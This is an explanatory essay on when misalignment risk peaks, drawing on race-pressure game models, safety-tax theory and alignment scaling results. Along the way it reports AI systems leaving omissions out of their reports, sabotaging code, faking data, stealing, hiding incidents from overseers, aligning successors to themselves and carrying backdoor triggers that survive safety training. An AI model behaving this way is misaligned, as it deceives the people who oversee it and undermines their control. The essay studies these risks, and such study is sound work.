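# Whether race pressure and immature safety tools make the arrival of transformative AI the time of greatest misalignment risk

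## What the claim says and the terms it uses

Misalignment risk is the danger that an AI system will pursue aims its developers and users did not intend, and do great harm in the process. Researchers who take this danger seriously disagree about when it will be greatest. Some make the early-peak claim, which is that the risk will be greatest when the first systems able to transform the world arrive, because companies and states will then be competing hardest and their methods for controlling such systems will be at their crudest. The later-peak reply is that most of the risk comes with far more capable systems, because they can do more damage and developers will build them under equal or worse pressure, with safety tools that have not kept up.

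People who accept the early-peak claim will want safety work done soon and aimed at systems only somewhat better than today's, while those who accept the reply will worry that this work takes time needed for a harder problem.

As of December 2026, the best AI models work for long stretches as autonomous agents, often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and do a growing share of AI companies' own research. One OpenAI model refuted the planar unit-distance conjecture, a geometry problem that had been open for 80 years, and the summary of its reasoning alone filled 125 pages, as the Harvard and OpenAI computer scientist Boaz Barak recounts in *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026).

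### Four terms

Transformative AI is AI able to change the world on the scale of the industrial revolution, for example by automating most research. In *How we could stumble into AI catastrophe*, Holden Karnofsky (2023), a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, uses a more specific definition, AI that can do essentially all the human work needed to speed up science and technology. His examples of systems approaching that level write papers on AI almost unaided and do much of the work of designing computer chips. Early transformative AI means the first systems to reach that level, roughly as able as skilled humans at research and planning.

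Superintelligence exceeds the best humans in nearly every field, and the terms "mild" and "strong" describe how large the gap is. *AI 2027* (2025), a scenario that narrates the near future month by month, gives a fictional example of the mild end. A single copy of its system "Agent-4" is better at AI research than any human. The company in the scenario runs 300,000 copies at about 50 times human thinking speed, so each week is like a year for the copies. Strong superintelligence is harder to picture. Karnofsky compares preparing for it to preparing for first contact with extraterrestrials, and says the comparison "barely feels like an analogy".

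Ryan Greenblatt of the safety group Redwood Research describes everyday examples of existing misalignment in *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026). When he gave Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 a small research project that included reproducing a published paper, it often skipped substantial parts and didn't mention the omissions in its report. When he asked such a model directly whether it had followed all the instructions, it typically admitted immediately that it had not. Greenblatt attributes this behavior to training that rewards the appearance of success, and sees no sign of a coherent hidden plan. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) reports more serious cases, in which frontier models acting as agents in high-stakes tests sabotaged code and assisted fraud.

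Barak calls the common kind "bounded misalignment". The model misreads the task, or pursues it by means the user would have forbidden, but the failure is still related to the task. A scheming model instead pretends to do the task while covertly pursuing an unrelated long-term goal. Barak thinks current models do not scheme, but says he cannot rule out that more capable ones will. He also expects that bounded misalignment could cause extreme harm once people rely on AI where the stakes are high enough.

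Alignment tools are methods for giving AI systems the intended aims and for checking that they have them. The most basic is training, which rewards wanted behaviour and penalises the rest. Many developers also use a second AI to review the work of the first. Greenblatt found that this gives a reasonable picture in straightforward cases, but that reviewers sometimes accepted a misleading write-up even when he had told them to look for the kind of cheating it concealed. Researchers hope to build such arrangements into "scalable oversight", in which AI helps people supervise systems smarter than themselves. Greenblatt told Transformer, for its article *No, alignment isn’t solved*, that baseline versions of scalable oversight had worked better than he expected, though less effort had gone into developing them than he had hoped.

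### The argument as premises

The early-peak claim rests on four premises.

1. A system need not be superintelligent to cause a catastrophe.
2. Rivalry between developers is fiercest when the prize first comes within reach.
3. Safety methods are newest at that same moment.
4. Afterwards the pressure eases, or the tools catch up.

Karnofsky defended the opening premise at length in *Holden Karnofsky on how AIs might take over*, an 80,000 Hours interview about takeover by AIs no smarter than humans. In his scenarios, the AIs get their power from the work they are given. Once they manage companies' finances, fly drone fleets and build other AIs, they could do enormous damage without unprecedented genius.

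Race pressure is the incentive to spend less on safety to keep up with a rival or stay ahead of one. *Racing through a minefield* (Karnofsky, 2022) describes the resulting dilemma: moving too fast could lead to catastrophe, but moving too slowly could let someone less cautious develop transformative AI first. This explains why a developer who is worried about safety might still hurry, but it does not show that the hurry is greatest when transformative AI first arrives.

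Safety methods would be immature when transformative AI arrives partly because of what Karnofsky calls the lab mice problem. Researchers cannot properly study how an AI deceives and manipulates people until some AI is good at it, much as a doctor can learn only so much about human patients from mice. The tools therefore get their first realistic test on the systems they are supposed to make safe.

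*If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine*, a response to a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares that predicts human extinction, describes one way safety tools might later catch up. Developers would first create AI agents about as capable as humans and as trustworthy as the most trustworthy people alive, then direct them to solve the remaining problems of aligning much smarter systems. Barak is wary of relying on this. He argues in *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) that alignment needs repeated rounds of experiment, which AI can assist but not replace, and that companies will meanwhile keep deploying AI in increasingly high-stakes settings.

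The conclusion needs premises 1 and 4. If only a superintelligence could cause a catastrophe, the first transformative systems would carry almost no catastrophic risk, however hard their makers were racing. If nothing improved afterwards, risk would keep rising with capability and never peak. Fierce rivalry and untried methods make the early period more dangerous, but they can't by themselves make it the *most* dangerous. The claim would still hold if rivalry stayed constant, provided the tools improved enough.

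The word "enough" implies a further condition. The same flaw does more harm in a more capable system, so better tools or lighter pressure must outweigh the growth in capability. If a monitoring method becomes twice as good while systems become ten times harder to monitor, monitoring is less effective than before. One can therefore accept all four premises as worded and still reject the conclusion.

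Barak considers a case where developers use each AI to help build the next, and he models the series as one continuously changing system whose misalignment follows some differential equation. He finds it hard to believe that the rate of change will be exactly zero, so misalignment will either grow or shrink. He is optimistic that with enough investment it can be made to shrink as capability rises, but says this "remains to be seen". The early-peak claim requires either that misalignment shrinks or that something outside the equation, such as a treaty between the leading states, offsets its growth.

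### Early statements of the worry

Karnofsky published his stories in January 2023 as illustrations, not forecasts. He assumed that transformative AI arrives in a world much like the present one, with little advance preparation. In the stories, companies sell modest products such as customer-service AIs a few years before it arrives. These products give false information and sometimes offend people. Developers train the bad behaviour away, as far as anyone can tell, and some observers conclude that the market takes care of safety.

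Then the systems become about as useful to a research team as a top human scientist. They speed up work on algorithms and chips. They could speed up safety research too, but that field remains a niche and gets far less of their effort. Some AIs fake data to make new algorithms look better, steal money when their task is to earn it, and manipulate the people who train them. Companies respond as before, by training against each behaviour. Such incidents become rarer, but in the story this is because the AIs have become more careful not to get caught.

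Karnofsky imagines an argument inside one of these companies. A manager points to a chart showing a steep fall in incidents and proposes a model ten times larger. A colleague objects that the chart would look the same if the AIs were getting better at hiding incidents. Each time the colleague suggests a precaution (a pause, regulation, tighter security, a bigger budget for speculative safety research), the answer is that competitors will pull ahead. By the time strong warnings appear, including a bank theft in which the bank's own AIs disabled the security system, many people want to halt development, but it is too late. Before anyone has diagnosed an incident, developers have already greatly improved on the AI behind it.

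The story makes a vivid case for the first three premises but not the fourth, because humans lose control before any safer period can follow. It shows how the early period could be bad without showing that it would be worse than what would come later. Karnofsky also says that his argument is nowhere near watertight. In a companion piece, *Success without dignity*, he calls danger "likely by default - but not assured" and allows that relatively moderate investments, for instance in using AIs to supervise other AIs, could make training feedback highly accurate.

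In Karnofsky's account, developers mostly believe their fixes have worked. Some researchers instead expect companies to deploy systems they can see are misaligned. In a comment on Barak's essay *Machines of Faithful Obedience* (2025), one researcher found it "pretty plausible" that developers would deploy an AI after catching it, or an earlier model, trying to escape or to sabotage research. The reasoning is that AI progress is fast and misalignment is hard to study, partly because the systems under study may not cooperate, so a fix may not be ready when the next release is due. An arms race would make this more likely.

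Barak's reply compared AI with software security. He said that for years many companies did the minimum needed to avoid being obviously broken, and that Microsoft made security its highest priority only after huge scandals. He hopes AI developers will not have to learn the same way. Both sides accept that the market alone will provide too little safety. They disagree about whether clear evidence of scheming would make developers change course in time. No developer has yet had to make that choice with transformative AI.

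Greenblatt takes the flaws he sees in released models as a sign that companies will operate sloppily later, because they are in a huge rush. But he also gave about a 70 percent chance that the specific problems he described would be greatly reduced within a year. He expects similar misalignment to persist on tasks that are very hard to check. This is a problem for the hope that AI will solve alignment, because much alignment research is very hard to check.

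### Where the peak could fall, and what "most risk" means

There are three main views on when risk peaks. Karnofsky comes closest to choosing early transformative AI, since the catastrophe he describes starts with systems around the human level, but he does not rank the stages. Owen Cotton-Barratt, in *AI safety tax dynamics* (2024), chooses mild to moderate superintelligence, arguing that the extra effort needed for safety is highest there. John Wentworth, in *The case against AI control research*, attributes most of the risk to superintelligence proper, and his simplified model has no intermediate stage.

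These answers are easier to compare if we distinguish the risk at each stage from the total risk. The risk at a stage is the chance of catastrophe during that stage, given that no catastrophe happened in an earlier stage. The total risk is the chance of catastrophe at any stage. If the risks at three successive stages are *a*, *b* and *c*, the total is 1 − (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*)(1 − *c*).

A reader of Wentworth's essay made up numbers for a two-stage version, with a 10 percent risk from early transformative AI and a 99 percent risk from superintelligence. The total risk is then 1 − 0.9 × 0.01, or 99.1 percent. Halving the early risk lowers the total only to about 99 percent, while halving the later risk lowers it to about 55 percent. With numbers like these, the later stage is much riskier by any measure.

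With other numbers, the measures give different answers. Suppose, for illustration, that the early stage lasts one year and carries a 10 percent risk, and that a later stage lasts ten years at 3 percent a year. The early year is by far the most dangerous, but the later stage adds about 24 percentage points to the total risk, against 10 for the early stage, because it lasts longer. Someone who says that risk peaks early and someone who says that most of it comes later could then both be right.

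A catastrophe can also be hard to date, because its causes may come before the harm. In *AI 2027*, researchers find signs that Agent-4 is working against them. A rival Chinese project is two months behind, and an oversight committee votes 6–4 to keep using the system. Agent-4 then designs its successor to serve Agent-4's aims instead of the company's. The harm comes from superintelligence, but part of the cause is that the company had already relied too heavily on alignment research by Agent-3, an earlier, weaker model.

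## How risk can peak before capability does

Risk depends on both a system's capability and whether developers have done enough safety work for that kind of system. A very powerful system that gets the little safety work it needs may be less dangerous than a weaker one that needs a lot but gets only a little. Risk can therefore fall as capability grows, provided the shortfall in safety work shrinks enough.

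The extra effort needed to make a system safe, as a share of the effort spent on making it capable, is usually called the safety tax. A 10 percent tax means one dollar of safety work for every ten dollars of capability work. The required tax is distinct from the tax developers pay, which is the effort they actually put into safety. Machine-learning researchers often use the term more narrowly. In *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025), it means the general ability a model loses when developers train it on safety data. The broader tax includes this loss as well as safety research and the running cost of safeguards.

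A developer can close the gap with better safety technology, which gives more safety for each bit of usefulness given up, or with a larger safety budget. Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* makes this distinction. Race pressure holds the budget down because money spent on safety can't be spent on performance, as in the model behind *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*.

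### Safety tax functions

Cotton-Barratt set out the general theory in *Safety tax functions* (2024), before applying it to AI. He wanted to reconcile talk of solving the alignment problem, after which the work could stop, with talk of a safety tax, which sounds permanent. He treats both as special cases of one function, which gives how much safety investment *S* a technology needs at each level of capability *C*.

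Error-correcting codes are an example of what he calls a once-and-done problem. Once engineers learned to recover a message from a noisy signal, they could keep applying the method with very little effort. Computer security is an ongoing problem, because each advance in the underlying infrastructure creates new ways to attack it. Most problems have features of both kinds. Error-correcting codes permanently reduce efficiency by a small amount, and individual security holes often have clean fixes.

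If *S* and *C* both measure total spending so far, the required tax is the ratio *S*/*C*. When a problem only has to be solved once, *S* stops growing while *C* keeps rising, so the tax shrinks toward zero. If the solution costs $100 million, for example, the tax is 10 percent when developers have spent $1 billion on capability and 0.1 percent when they have spent $100 billion. For an ongoing problem, the tax stays flat if safety costs grow in proportion to capability spending and rises if they grow faster.

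A technology too weak to hurt anyone needs almost no safety work. At full maturity, nothing general is left to discover about making it more capable or safer, so the safety tax covers only running the known safeguards. Somewhere in between, developers have to both run safeguards and do the research to find them, so the tax can peak there. Cotton-Barratt thinks this is the typical case, but the tax could also have several peaks as the technology passes through different regimes, or no peak above its final level. The latter is most likely if people finished the safety research before they finished making the technology efficient.

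The height of the peak probably matters most for whether the world can cope. If the required tax never exceeds 0.1 percent, developers should manage fairly easily, but if it ever reaches 1,000 times the spending on capability, they will need "some very serious coordination". He ranks suddenness second. After a large jump in capability, almost all new work might have to go into safety for a while, which is harder to arrange than a gradual shift. A short peak is easier to handle than a long one, because people may accept a one-off effort. The tax's final level matters too, because competition will by then have had plenty of time to erode any agreement to pay it.

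The single curve treats a system as either safe or unsafe, but in practice more investment only reduces the risk. Cotton-Barratt replaces the curve with a set of contours, each showing the tax needed to hold risk to a given level. The contours lie close together when engineers understand a problem well, but they may lie far apart for AI because we have little idea how hard the problem is. The same 10 percent tax could turn out to be more than enough or far too little.

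### Where the peak falls for AI

In applying this to AI, Cotton-Barratt considers only existential catastrophe, meaning outcomes like human extinction or permanent loss of control. He thinks the required tax is low for early transformative AI, because such systems have few ways to cause a catastrophe that large.

He considers three routes. An AI could try to build an independent power base, perhaps through a crime syndicate, but it would have to outcompete existing criminals who also use AI. It could try to set up its own leading AI lab, but it would need enormous computing power and would have to keep a large organization secret. Or it could live as a parasite inside an existing lab, steering research its own way. The lab would have all the hard power, so the AI would need an overwhelming advantage in information, and the lab could make this much harder by looking for it.

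The parasite route seems the weakest part of the case for a low early tax. It relies on labs looking for misalignment, and *AI 2027* portrays a lab that finds evidence of it and carries on. The AIs in Karnofsky's scenarios also manage companies and drones from the start, so they would not need to build a power base from nothing. *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of regulatory proposals from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, includes a rule that companies could use only models at least nine months old for AI research. The rule is partly meant to delay the point at which AIs can sabotage research and align the next model to themselves.

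Cotton-Barratt expects the tax to be lower again by the time of strong superintelligence, because the theory will have matured. He thinks it obvious that some way of structuring a mind would make it do useful and safe thinking. The first such minds may need a lot of oversight, but researchers should later find designs that are safe by construction. Moderately superintelligent systems would be dangerous if badly aligned, so people and AIs will have had a lot of practice at alignment by then. They would still have to learn how each new system behaves, but they would no longer be working out the basic theory as they did so. He also expects wider agreement about which technical paths are dangerous, which would make it easier to coordinate on accepting a high tax if one were still necessary.

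In the middle, AI is powerful enough to cause an existential catastrophe and the theory is unfinished. This is also when automated capabilities research is most likely to get far ahead of automated safety research. Before mild superintelligence, people's ability to automate different fields advances at human speed, so no field can get very far ahead. Strong superintelligence can probably automate everything well, and progress then depends on how people choose to allocate computing power. The period in between may be the only one in which AI is superhuman at some kinds of research and mediocre at others. Cotton-Barratt points out that this argument is symmetrical, so safety could be the field that pulls ahead, but the period is still risky because either could happen.

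He expects capabilities research to go first for two reasons. First, progress in capabilities is easier to score, and AI improves fastest at work with a clear score. Alignment is harder to score because, according to *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), capability researchers show what a system can do, while alignment researchers must show what nobody can make it do, including under conditions absent from the test. By that standard, the 0.1 percent of cases that failed are more informative than a benchmark score of 99.9 percent. Second, recognizing a safe direction for research may take philosophical judgment that building a faster chip does not.

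METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do "well specified tasks" about twice as fast as a year earlier, and attributed much of this to help from AI (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). This is evidence that AI already speeds up progress that is easy to measure, but it doesn't show whether safety research sped up as much. Outsiders can only partly check the estimate, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

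Will Aldred, a commenter on Cotton-Barratt's post, doubted that the philosophical gap would close by itself. He gave a 30 or 40 percent chance that superintelligence would be philosophically competent by default, even if developers had made it try to do what they wanted. He noted that o1, OpenAI's leading model in late 2024, did far better in subjects with clear right answers, such as calculus, than in free-form writing.

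Cotton-Barratt replied that he was relying only on "weak" philosophical competence, meaning skill at reasoning about questions that have empirical answers but cannot be tested directly. One such question is whether a proposed AI would do something that its makers, if well informed, would regard as terrible. Developers could select for this skill by posing toy problems whose answers they already know. That seems a reasonable hope, but it requires the skill to carry over from toy problems to real ones, which is Karnofsky's lab mice problem again.

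Cotton-Barratt thinks the immediate successors to the first transformative systems are more dangerous than either those first systems or strong superintelligence. This puts him at odds with both the early-peak claim and the later-peak reply, though he agrees with the early-peak claim that the tools eventually catch up. He still wants safety work on the first systems, since they bring the first appreciable risk and nobody can go back and deal with it later. But he would also like political groundwork for accepting a much higher safety tax soon afterwards.

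In an example from AI Futures Project, going from AI that fully automates coding to AI that beats top human experts at virtually everything takes 18 months at full speed. On that timeline, a risk peak at the first transformative systems and one at mild superintelligence might be only a year or two apart. Where the peak falls therefore matters more for choosing which systems to prepare for than for deciding when to start preparing.

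### A worked example

The following numbers are invented. Suppose developers' actual safety tax is 8 percent during early transformative AI, 10 percent during mild to moderate superintelligence and 15 percent during strong superintelligence, while the required tax at the same stages is 5, 40 and 10 percent. The table gives the shortfall in percentage points for these figures and two variations.

| Stage | Paid | Required | Shortfall | Shortfall if strong superintelligence requires 80% | Shortfall if early systems require 20% |
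|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early transformative AI | 8% | 5% | none | none | 12 |
| Mild to moderate superintelligence | 10% | 40% | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Strong superintelligence | 15% | 10% | none | 65 | none |

In the base case, only the middle stage falls short of the safety it requires. The share devoted to safety is lowest at the first stage, as we would expect if race pressure were worst then, but that stage requires so little that the share is enough.

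Raising the last requirement to 80 percent moves the peak to strong superintelligence, with a shortfall of 65 points. This roughly matches the reply that risk peaks later. Developers put more into safety at that stage than ever before, but the requirement has grown by more.

Raising the first requirement to 20 percent opens a shortfall of 12 points at the start. Danger begins earlier but still peaks in the middle. With everything else unchanged, the peak would move to the first stage only if that requirement exceeded 38 percent. The early-peak claim requires either that the first systems are nearly as hard to make safe as their successors, or that developers will devote much more to safety by the time the successors arrive. The second is possible, since Gan (2026) points out in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* that in some economic models, society shifts resources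 toward safety as it grows richer.

A shortfall isn't a probability, though, and ten missing points may matter much more for a stronger system. Gan offers one way to get from safety effort to risk. Let *F* be capability, rising from 0 to 1, and let *S* now stand for accumulated safety knowledge. The chance of catastrophe per month, if none has happened yet, is

[*h*(*F*) + *k*(*F*) × (speed of progress)] × e^(−*S*).

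Here *h* is the danger of spending time at a given capability level, and *k* is the danger of each step to a higher one. Knowledge, *S*, scales both down, so adding about 0.69 to *S* halves all later risk. Gan borrows a 75 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed from an AI Futures Project example and assumes that three quarters of the cumulative hazard falls in the second half of capability development. Together these imply a 29 percent risk in the first half and a 65 percent risk in the second for a world that survives the first.

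In this model, raising safety's share of computing power from 5 to about 15 percent, by taking it from customers, cuts the overall risk from 75 to about 58 percent. Using the same total amount for safety but more of it early cuts the risk to 51 percent, because knowledge gained early reduces all later risk. So safety work can reduce risk the most when it is done early, even if most of the danger comes later.

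But the baseline assumes that danger ends once AI reaches the top capability level. When Gan lets a quarter of the final hazard persist at that level, fading as knowledge grows, a nearly identical steady 15 percent policy leaves an 85 percent risk. When all of it persists, the risk is 99 percent. The result depends heavily on whether the last stage is safe, which is an input to the model.

Figures for the share of resources labs devote to safety are slightly easier to find than figures for the share they need to devote. Safety work took about 6 percent of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research and development on July 13–20, 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). The estimate comes from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, and Gan notes that it relies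 on best-effort labels for a single week. Publication counts are a poor substitute for such estimates. In a discussion of *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, one commenter objected that labs publish little of the frontier work that would have to be counted.

Proposed shares are higher. OpenAI pledged to devote 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by 2023 to aligning superintelligence, over four years. AI Futures Project suggests that the law should require companies to devote about 5 percent at first, and perhaps 25 percent later, to safety research that they must publish. We can't determine the required share from any of these figures.

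### Measuring the tax in advance

Nobody can check Cotton-Barratt's curve until the systems it describes exist. Until then, researchers can at best measure how the effort needed for safety changes across smaller models, and Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, found no earlier paper that had done so directly. Canale models the effort needed to reduce a particular risk to a fixed target as *aN*^α, where *N* is model size. If the budget grows in proportion to *N*, the tax, or the share of the budget this effort takes, scales as *N*^(α−1). As models grow, the tax falls if α is below 1 and rises if α is above 1.

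The first results are fairly encouraging. Canale reanalyzed public data on small text classifiers that researchers had trained to resist attacks. The computing power needed to get the attacks' success rate below 10 percent grew with model size *N* as *N*^0.60. As a share of the computing power used for the original training, it fell from about 0.3 percent for the smallest model to 0.03 percent for the largest.

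In a pilot study of language models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, the exponent was −0.05 for correcting false answers and 0.48 for correcting statements such as a wish for power. For correcting sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with the user, it was 0.89, but this estimate was too uncertain to tell whether the true value was above or below 1.

Canale also planted a hidden behavior activated by a secret trigger. A few hundred training examples removed it when the defender knew the trigger, but safety training without that knowledge failed at four of the five model sizes. The encouraging results mostly concern flaws that researchers already know how to look for.

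Canale proves that small models can be a misleading guide to larger ones when several risks grow at different rates, but makes no claim about frontier models. Suppose a tax has two parts, 10% × *N*^(−½) and 0.1% × *N*^½. At *N* = 1 the total is 10.1 percent. At *N* = 100 it has dropped to 2 percent, and a researcher might conclude that scale is solving the problem. But at *N* = 10,000 it is back to 10.1 percent, and at a million it is about 100 percent, because the second part, which was too small to notice at first, keeps growing.

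On logarithmic axes, a sum of power laws like this one always curves upward, so it can't rise and then fall. With fixed methods that follow such laws, the tax therefore has no peak in the middle. Cotton-Barratt's hump requires methods that improve as capability grows, lowering the constants and exponents. He expects such improvement, but this makes the fall after his peak a prediction about future discoveries, which can't be extrapolated from a trend in present-day tools.

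A new AI paradigm could also push the tax back up. Cotton-Barratt grants that new kinds of AI might make existing alignment practices obsolete, though he expects some higher-level lessons to survive. This is more worrying if AI is doing the research, because the automation that is supposed to complete the theory of alignment would also speed up the search for designs the theory does not cover. The tax might then peak repeatedly, with each peak starting before developers had finished dealing with the last.

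A more pessimistic argument is that the permitted alignment error must approach zero as capability grows. *The Alignment Trap* (2025) reaches this conclusion by assuming that society tolerates a smaller chance of catastrophe from more capable systems, and that a larger alignment error never makes catastrophe less likely. This doesn't show that the tax rises, because reducing error might be cheap. If each new method cut errors tenfold for the same money, developers could keep up for a long time. The pessimistic conclusion also depends on the claim that near-perfect safety becomes too expensive or too complex to verify.

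### Concentrating the tax on a few tasks

Developers might be able to afford even a very high safety tax if they did not have to pay it on everything. Gooen (2026, *Can the Safety Tax Be Highly Concentrated?*) proposes using expensive, specialized agents only for the small fraction of tasks that carry catastrophic risk. If 0.1 percent of an AI system's actions cost 100 times as much as usual and the rest cost the same, the total bill rises by about 10 percent, so a competitor who skipped the precautions would gain only a small advantage.

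The extra money could pay for more checking while the AI works, or for different models optimized for transparency and vetted more heavily. Gooen suggests identifying the critical tasks by starting with fairly obvious ones, such as developing and deploying frontier models. Companies could also redesign their processes so that dangerous decisions pass through a narrow channel, much as they give a few trusted employees access to the bank account and make everyone else file a request. Governments might eventually require approved agents for certain AI development decisions.

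Gooen acknowledges that the idea in *Can the Safety Tax Be Highly Concentrated?* fails if risk is spread too widely across tasks, though he doubts it will be. One reader asked what the "top n% of tasks" was a percentage of, and pointed out that companies already run classifiers to catch dangerous requests. Gooen answered that those classifiers mainly refuse openly hazardous questions, such as how to make a bomb. He meant legitimate work where a mistake would be terrible, such as maintaining a production database for a nuclear weapons program.

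The total resources needed depend heavily on what fraction of actions is critical. If 1 percent of actions each take a hundred times the usual resources, the total roughly doubles. The critical fraction may be largest when Cotton-Barratt expects the required tax to peak, because AI will then be doing much of the research on its successors and could hide sabotage in ordinary-looking work. In the July week that Anthropic measured, AI-driven research and development already took about 12 percent of its research computing power, EconoTimes reported. If all of that work needed a hundred times the resources, the total would be about thirteen times as large, so the proposal depends on finding a much smaller critical part within AI research.

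## How competition lowers safety effort

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a technical report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, uses a simple mathematical game to show how race pressure can lower safety effort. Later researchers have added luck, repeated choices and shared danger to the game, which has changed some of the original conclusions.

### A race with one winner

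In the 2013 model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability, *c*, is a random number between 0 and a maximum, µ, with every value equally likely. Each team then chooses a safety level, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

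Skipping every precaution adds 1 to a team's score. If µ is 10, this seldom changes who wins because skill matters much more, but if µ is 0.5, it outweighs any difference in skill.

A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI succeeds and 0 if anyone's AI causes a disaster. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* measures enmity. At *e* = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

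Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team would gain by changing only its own. In the simplest case, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. This assumption had some basis in 2013, when research groups knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build or which approach would succeed.

All the teams are then in the same position, so they choose the same *s* and each wins with probability 1/*n*. Suppose one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning is worth *s* to it and a rival's win is worth (1 − *e*)*s*, a difference of *es*, so the expected gain is ε*es*/µ. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and in that case it is now ε more likely to cause a disaster, so the expected loss is ε/*n*.

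In equilibrium the gain equals the loss, so *es*/µ = 1/*n*, which gives

*s* = µ/(*en*),

up to a maximum of 1. The chance of disaster is 1 − µ/(*en*), or zero if µ is at least *en*.

More enmity between teams lowers safety because it makes winning matter more. Adding teams also lowers safety. Extra rivals don't change what a team gains by cutting corners, but they reduce the harm the team expects from doing so, because a team that will probably lose seldom suffers the consequences of its own recklessness.

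When each team knows only its own capability, it chooses *s* = *c*/(*en* − *e* + 1), again capped at 1, so the least capable teams take the most risk. If µ is below *en* − *e* + 1, the chance of disaster is 1 − *n*µ/[(*n* + 1)(*en* − *e* + 1)].

When every team's capability is public, the leader's choice of safety depends on the gap ∆ between the two strongest teams. To overtake a leader with safety *s*, the runner-up has to cut its own safety to just below *s* − ∆, and its chance of a good outcome falls to the same level. Staying behind is worth (1 − *e*)*s* to the runner-up. The two options are equal when *s* = ∆/*e*, so this is the most safety the leader can choose without making it worthwhile for the runner-up to overtake. Averaging over the possible gaps gives a disaster risk of 1 − µ/[*e*(*n* + 1)] when µ is below *e*. For larger µ, the formula has an additional term, + (µ − *e*)^(*n*+1)/[*e*(*n*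 + 1)µ^*n*].

The table shows the chance of disaster for *e* = 1 and µ = 1.5.

| What teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0.25 | 0.70 |
| Their own capability | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Everyone's capability | about 0.52 | 0.75 |

In the first row, two teams choose *s* = 1.5/2 = 0.75 and five choose 1.5/5 = 0.3. With two teams, the risk doubles when each learns its own capability. A team that doesn't know its capability has less reason to gamble, since it might well be the stronger one, but a team that knows it is weak also knows that cutting corners is its best hope. Public knowledge of capabilities adds another danger because two strong teams may find out that they are almost equally capable.

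Lowering enmity (*e*) from 1 to 0.5 greatly reduces the risk for two teams, to zero with no information, 0.33 with private information and 0.30 with public information. Public information is slightly safer than private information at this level of enmity, so even in the original model, more information doesn't always increase the risk.

Adding teams generally raises the risk, but it reduces it when teams have private information and µ is high. At µ = 10 and *e* = 1, the risk is about 1.3 percent with two teams and 0.5 percent with five. Only weak teams take risks in this case, and the strongest team is less likely to be weak when there are more teams.

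### Finding out that a rival is far away

In the 2013 model, the team with the higher score always wins, however small its lead. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) instead models a race between two states in which the chance of winning rises smoothly with a state's lead. A number *m*, called decisiveness, sets how steeply it rises. A lead of 0.1 gives a 52 percent chance of winning at *m* = 1, 65 percent at *m* = 6 and over 99 percent at *m* = 50. As *m* goes to infinity, the rule becomes that of the 2013 model.

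An earlier version of the paper, *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, reports that more decisive races are "weakly more dangerous under most parameter values". "Weakly" means that greater decisiveness either raises the risk or leaves it unchanged. If extra speed hardly improves the odds of winning, competitors have little reason to give up safety for it.

The paper also corrects the result about information. Rivals who learn each other's capabilities may cut corners if they find they are close, but may compete less if they find they are far apart. The first effect outweighs the second only when the race is highly decisive. With enmity of 0.9 and µ of 1.44, public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge when *m* is above about 6, and safer below that. Complete ignorance is still at least as safe as private knowledge, though developers can hardly avoid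 knowing their own capabilities.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the private case with the missile race of the 1950s. Soviet leaders boasted of their missile production without proving it, and the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviets were far ahead. The United States responded with a rapid buildup, and by 1961, when it learned that the estimates were wrong, it had 40 missiles to the Soviet Union's 4. This fits the prediction that a country takes more risk when it believes it is behind. But the United States went on to build over 1,000 missiles by 1965, even though it knew it was ahead, so fear of being behind can't fully explain the buildup.

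Their example of decisiveness matters more for timing. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists in several countries were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942, the American and British governments could forecast fairly well how long a bomb would take. The United States then spent heavily to build one quickly, and it later went ahead with the first test although some of its physicists still worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. If AI follows this pattern, developers will cut more corners on safety as the route to transformative AI becomes clearer. That would support the premise that rivalry is most intense when transformative AI is close. This is only one case, though, and the United States also entered the war in those years, which would have raised enmity too.

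In the 2013 model only the winner can cause a disaster, but in reality a losing developer may also run dangerous systems. When Emery-Xu and colleagues let overall safety depend on both rivals, each invests less in safety because its own precautions provide only part of the protection. In the two-team example above, the risk of disaster rises from 0.25 to about 0.63 under their formula if the winner's and loser's safety count equally and neither team knows its own capability.

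### Better safety tools and risk compensation

Developers in a race can use better safety methods to take more risk with capability instead of making their systems safer. Economists call this risk compensation, or the Peltzman effect, after Sam Peltzman, who argued in 1975 that drivers had largely offset improvements in car safety by driving more dangerously. Training models on human feedback may have had a similar effect in AI. It makes a given model more reliable, which may make companies comfortable releasing more capable ones.

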